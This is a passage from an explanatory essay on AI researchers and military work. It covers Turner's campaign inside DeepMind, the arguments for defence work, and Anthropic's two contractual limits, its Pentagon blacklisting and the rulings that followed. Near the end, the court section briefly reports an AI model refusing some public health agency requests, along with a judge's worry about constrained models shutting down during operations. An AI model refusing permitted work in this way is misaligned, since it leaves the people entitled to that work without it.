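Turner's efforts began in January 2026 with a different contract. After federal officers killed two people, he wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to parts of the Department of Homeland Security. When the Pentagon began pressing AI companies to accept its terms, he also tried to keep Google from agreeing to them.

Turner concentrated on Dean, whose departure he thought would be a disaster for Google. He persuaded Dean to sign the court brief supporting Anthropic, then had lunch with him in March. Turner wanted Dean to threaten to leave if Google accepted the Pentagon's terms, because he thought the pledge required it. He also sent Hassabis 25 pages of proposed contract limits and oversight rules. Hassabis passed them to senior policy staff, who never gave Turner their assessment.

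Turner learned of the deal through a group chat on Signal. He left DeepMind on 9 June without another job. He later wrote that signatories have three honest options: explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, explain why they no longer hold to it, or quit. He argues that pledges depend on credibility, and that if well-known signatories stay and say nothing, companies and governments will learn to ignore the next promise too.

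That argument holds even if Turner is wrong about what "support" means. A signatory who believes the contract is compatible with the pledge could explain why in a few sentences. Others could then judge the reasons and would know what the promise covers. But executives may have to keep negotiations confidential, and openly criticizing their employer could reduce their influence over later contracts.

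Hassabis has come closest to explaining himself. He has argued publicly that democracies should lead in AI, and after Google revised its AI Principles in 2025, he said that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner points out that Hassabis himself had announced the removal of the exclusions on weapons and surveillance. Neither of Hassabis's statements explains how the pledge fits with a contract signed more than a year later.

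Hassabis has also said that he wanted a seat "at the table" when safety questions came up. This is probably the best moral argument for staying, because someone who resigns loses the chance to object to the next contract. Turner responds "What steering?", since the people with seats did not obtain a single binding limit. He accepts that Hassabis may have averted something worse, and that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. Objections inside the company may therefore still work when a project is plainly a weapon, but they are harder to raise against a general-purpose model, whose uses the company cannot see.

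### One participant's account

Most of what is known about this campaign comes from Turner, and some of his conclusions are guesses. He infers that Dean never threatened to leave, because he would otherwise expect the contract to contain at least some binding limits. But the Pentagon had rejected such limits from Anthropic, so Google may have had to choose between weak terms and no contract. Dean could have objected strongly in private and lost. Turner has not said what Dean told him at lunch.

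Turner also criticises Stuart Russell, in whose laboratory he once worked. Russell had signed both the KAIST letter and the pledge, and had compared scientists' duty to refuse with doctors' refusal to take part in executions. According to Turner, Russell agreed at a conference in February 2026 to seek a statement from his organisation, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, supporting AI companies against government coercion, and promised a poll of its members. Turner says neither followed.

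Russell did tell the news agency AFP in 2025 that Google's retreat from its weapons policy was "unfortunate", as The Standard reported. Turner himself recalls that Russell called the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic an "extortion racket" at the conference. If Turner's account is right, Russell failed to do what he had said he would, but he did not breach the pledge, because signatories promise only that they won't support autonomous weapons themselves. Russell, Dean and Hassabis do not appear to have replied to Turner in public.

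Turner makes a similar complaint about Bengio and Hinton, who also signed the KAIST letter. He says they stayed publicly silent when defending limits on autonomous weapons meant opposing the US government. Speaking out was riskier than it had been in 2018. KAIST could do little to harm the foreign professors who boycotted it, while the US government had just retaliated against Anthropic. Turner suspects they stayed silent partly out of fear of the administration, but he doesn't know.

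Dean left Google in August 2026 to found a company. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive on the same day and became its chairman. DeepMind staff told Nolan that other researchers had left because of generous offers from rivals, frustration at falling behind, and the chance to get rich at companies about to go public. Turner credits Dean with honouring the pledge, but accepts that no public information ties his departure to the Pentagon contract. Dean left more than three months after Google signed the contract. Without a stated reason for his departure, other signatories can't tell whether he thought the pledge required him to go.

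## The case for doing defence work, and the replies to it

Some researchers and defence analysts think AI experts should do at least some military work. They argue that refusal is futile, makes military AI worse, weakens democracies, and delays machines that might spare civilians. Anthropic tried a compromise, accepting defence work but ruling out two uses.

### Keeping military AI lawful and reliable

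Three weeks after Google announced that it would leave Maven, Gregory Allen, who had led a study of AI for the US intelligence agencies, replied to the Google protesters in *Nature*. In *AI researchers should help with some military work* (2018), he argued that armed forces will adopt AI as surely as they adopted electricity, and that the change carries technical and ethical risks. He thought they would need talented researchers, including those at companies like Google, to help them stay "on the right side of ethical lines", so refusals create "a great moral hazard". Economists use "moral hazard" to describe situations in which people take risks because somebody else will bear the consequences. Allen presumably meant that researchers who refuse keep a clear conscience while soldiers and civilians live with a worse system.

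Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger at the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, told Knight (2018, *Why AI researchers shouldn’t turn their backs on the military*) that US defence leaders sincerely wanted people to remain responsible for lethal force. But nobody had worked out how to turn that wish into engineering guidance about which weapons to allow. Scharre wanted researchers to explain their concerns to officers and policymakers and help them understand what AI systems can't do.

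Someone who objects to weapons work can follow Scharre's advice more easily than Allen's. A researcher can brief generals on how image classifiers fail without building one for them, and such a briefing would not break the 2018 pledge.

The academics who backed Google's staff in May 2018 doubted that better engineering would fix the problems they saw in US drone strikes. In the *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers* (2018), organised by ICRAC, a committee of scholars who seek arms control for robots, they objected to strikes on people only because their behaviour in surveillance footage suggested that they were militants, and to the blanket classification of adult men as militants. If the rule for choosing targets is wrong, software that applies it more accurately does not protect the people it selects. The signatories thought the remedy was more accountability to international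 institutions and a better understanding of local conditions. They also expected commanders to cut back human review as they came to trust the software.

This reply to Allen is good when the problem is policy, but weaker when the problem is error. If a classifier mistakes a farm truck for a rocket launcher, good engineers can make such mistakes rarer. They have much less say over what officers do with a classifier that works. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked its models and had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon and cloud providers, however, tested each new model before the Pentagon approved it for operations. Allen's argument is therefore more persuasive for a researcher who would join the Pentagon to test systems than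 for one who would build them at a supplier.

### Whether someone else will do the work

A simpler argument is that another company will always take the contract, so refusing it changes nothing. Project Maven is a good test of this. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over shortly after Google left and has remained the main industry partner, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, another Washington think tank. The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025. A ceiling is only the most the Pentagon may spend, but this one was far above Google's $15 million share, so Google's departure plainly did not leave the programme short of money.

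Maven also moved beyond labelling video and closer to combat. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that by March 2026 every US combatant command used the Maven Smart System, a digital map and control platform. The deputy defence secretary planned to give it stable, long-term funding as part of an effort to link sensors with weapons. Maven also became harder to scrutinise. According to a Lawfare review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, the programme's budget is classified, and the Pentagon has kept it exempt from freedom-of-information requests since soon after the controversy at Google.

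Lawfare also noted reports that Maven had supported the US war on Iran and the capture of Venezuela's president in the first half of 2026. In Iran, Maven helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That averages about one target every minute and a half, though many officers can work at once and may have prepared targets in advance.

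One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek described press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

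Google's withdrawal did not stop Maven. It may have slowed the programme for a while, but nobody knows how fast Maven would have grown with Google's engineers on it.

An engineer who refused to work on Maven in order to stay out of it succeeded, regardless of what Palantir did next. "Someone else would have done it" is a poor excuse for the person who does it, and a court would not accept it from a getaway driver. Those who refused in 2018 have no part in the Minab strike, whatever investigators conclude about the software, though those who hoped to prevent such strikes failed.

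The claim that others will do the work also fits badly with Allen's. If good engineers are easy to replace, it makes little difference whether they take part or refuse. Someone who holds both views must believe that the replacements will be less able or less careful. Minab could support that belief, since a careful designer might have made the software warn officers that their intelligence was old. It could equally support the academics, who had predicted that commanders would trust such software too much.

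### Competition with other countries

Allen warned that the United States and its allies were losing their monopoly on technologies such as stealth aircraft, and that Russia and China also expected AI to underlie military power. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika raised a similar worry when they defended Google's change of policy in 2025. *Google scraps promise not to develop AI weapons* quotes them describing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) reported that they wanted democracies to lead it, guided by values such as freedom and equality. If that is right, a protest like the one at Google weakens only countries that tolerate protests, while their rivals continue the work.

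Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had removed restrictions on military uses in 2024, before Google lifted its ban on weapons and surveillance applications, according to *Google revises AI principles lifting ban on weapons and surveillance applications*. Days after Google's announcement, Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research group, told a conference for military veterans who run start-ups that he was "very glad" of the change, according to *Andrew Ng is ‘very glad’ Google dropped its AI weapons pledge*. In *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025), Human Rights Watch accused the company of backtracking on its own principles.

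Geoffrey Hinton's change of mind is more striking because he had signed the letter against KAIST. He told NBC News that Russia's war in Ukraine had made the relationship between AI and the military "more complicated" than he used to think, according to The Executive Brief's *Geoffrey Hinton says Ukraine made military AI “more complicated”*. He remains uneasy about the technology. Ukraine supports the case for defence work better than a general race for leadership does, because it is fighting off an invasion and its need for effective weapons is hard to dispute.

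But a democracy can need a strong army without needing every company to supply AI for every use. Alex Turner, a former DeepMind researcher, makes this point while granting, for the sake of argument, that the West would lose to authoritarian powers without autonomous weapons. Google could still choose which uses of its products to sell. The draft contract limits he sent to Hassabis would have ruled out autonomous targeting without human control and the untargeted profiling of people. They would have allowed uses such as missile defence, and auditors would have checked compliance without exposing classified operations.

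Turner also proposed a review board inside Google, staffed by the chief scientist, to advise on contracts. The cloud business would have two of the board's seven seats, and the board could cause a delay of at most ten days. Executives could overrule the board, but a yearly report to all AI employees would disclose that they had. A legal expert on military AI told him the draft was "actually pretty good" and suggested improvements.

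The draft's main weakness was that it required a customer willing to sign it. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" terms, so Google might have lost the work by insisting on limits. The review body also depended heavily on the chief scientist's judgement. Turner had Jeff Dean in mind, but Dean did not take up the idea and later left Google.

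Competition can also be a reason for restraint. Scharre told Knight that US leaders might feel forced to build autonomous weapons if other countries did, and called this "the real risk". A country that builds them first to stay ahead may give its rivals a reason to follow. The academics of 2018 wanted an international treaty partly for this reason. A treaty would work only if the main rivals joined and inspectors could tell autonomous drones from piloted ones, which may differ only in their software.

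### Machines that might obey the laws of war

Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who thought the KAIST boycott extreme, argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that robots might one day follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A frightened soldier may shoot at someone without being sure the person is armed, but a robot has no life to protect, so its designers can make it hold fire until the evidence is stronger. It feels no anger when soldiers in its unit are killed, and it might combine reports from many sensors faster than a person could. It could also record abuses by the soldiers around it. If Arkin is right, researchers who refuse this work are giving up a chance to save civilians.

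An essay in The Conversation gave a similar reason for not signing the 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons. Its author wanted researchers to study which of a soldier's duties machines can perform, so that governments could base policy on experiments. The author also rejected the idea that military work would tarnish AI, since Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking was among the field's origins.

The same essay lists the standard objections. Robots may be unable to tell a fighter from a civilian, or to judge whether killing a commander is worth the risk to children nearby. Nobody can blame or punish a machine. Cheap robots could make wars easier to start. Some people also believe that a machine should never decide to kill a person.

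Experiments could in principle settle whether robots are reliable enough, and better AI may weaken the objection that they aren't. But Arkin's comparison with frightened soldiers is too favourable to robots. The pilot of a remotely controlled drone is also out of danger and can wait, so an army can get part of the benefit while keeping a person in charge. An army would also decide how cautious its robots are. Google has already agreed to adjust its safety filters when the government asks, and a robot's restraints might be just as easy to loosen.

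Accountability is partly a legal problem. A soldier who shoots a prisoner can stand trial, but if a robot shoots one, the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer can blame one another. Lawmakers could hold commanders responsible for everything their weapons do, though it seems unfair to punish someone for a malfunction nobody could have foreseen.

The objection to delegating killing is different because it does not depend on how well a weapon performs. Someone who believes that only a person may decide to take a life would reject a robot even if it mistakenly killed half as many civilians as human soldiers do. Arkin's defenders would reply that sparing those civilians matters more.

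### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic accepted much of the case for defence work. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used a dedicated version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon did not object to these limits at first, and gave the company a top-secret clearance while they were in force, after 18 months of vetting.

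In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. In emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, Amodei explained that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data on Americans. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wished. Amodei was telling officials what his company's systems could not safely do, which was close to what Scharre had asked of AI experts in 2018.

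Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and that no supplier would have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which meant classing it as a danger to national security. Or he might treat it as essential to national security and invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

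Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial activity with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The Pentagon's best argument is that an elected government, unlike a company, answers to voters for how it fights, and that commanders need to know a tool will work when they use it lawfully. This argument does not depend on the claim that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system leaves the military uncertain about its operations.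 Michael said that Anthropic had expected officers to call the company in real time to request exceptions. If that is true, the officers had good reason to object.

In practice Anthropic kept little control over a model after delivering it. It could not alter the model or shut it down, and it could not see whether officers were keeping to the terms. The two limits were contractual promises, and Anthropic would probably have learned of a breach only from a leak.

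### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company went to two courts.

| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Designation | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Claim of retaliation | Upheld | Rejected |
| Effect | Struck down one designation, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors | Left the other designation in force |

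In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, but that the law on supply-chain risks concerned adversaries who might sabotage a system. She found no real evidence that Anthropic would do so. A week later, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist, according to *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026).

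The judges in Washington gave Hegseth more latitude. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quoted Judge Gregory Katsas about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. This fear had a small basis in experience, since the commercial version of Claude had refused some requests from the US public health agency in 2025, though Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, had already criticised Hegseth's decision at a hearing in May.

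According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

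### What limited refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business and harmed its reputation before a planned stock-market listing, Reuters reported. Anthropic is suing over this harm, so it has reason to estimate high. But Hegseth's order to contractors also threatened sales unrelated to the military, so the losses could easily have exceeded the value of its Pentagon agreement, which was at most $200 million.

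Refusing all military work might have harmed Anthropic less. Google left Maven in 2018 without comparable punishment, and even Thayer accepts that a company may turn the government down. Because Anthropic was already working inside classified systems when it insisted on its conditions, officials had contracts to cancel and a reason to call it unreliable. Total refusal would still have carried some risk, since Hegseth was also prepared to consider compelling the company to supply Claude.

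In return, Anthropic avoided agreeing to two uses it thought wrong. The Pentagon could still turn to other suppliers for them, on "any lawful use" terms. The limits also did not keep Claude out of war. They allow a system that recommends targets for officers to approve, so Claude's reported role in Maven was compatible with Anthropic's position. To those who protested against Maven in 2018, that role would look like the kind of work they had refused.

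The government still wanted Anthropic's technology. By April the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, and Amodei was discussing it with White House officials. A supplier whose models are easier to replace would have less to bargain with. Anthropic argued in its petition for a rehearing that the September ruling leaves US companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.
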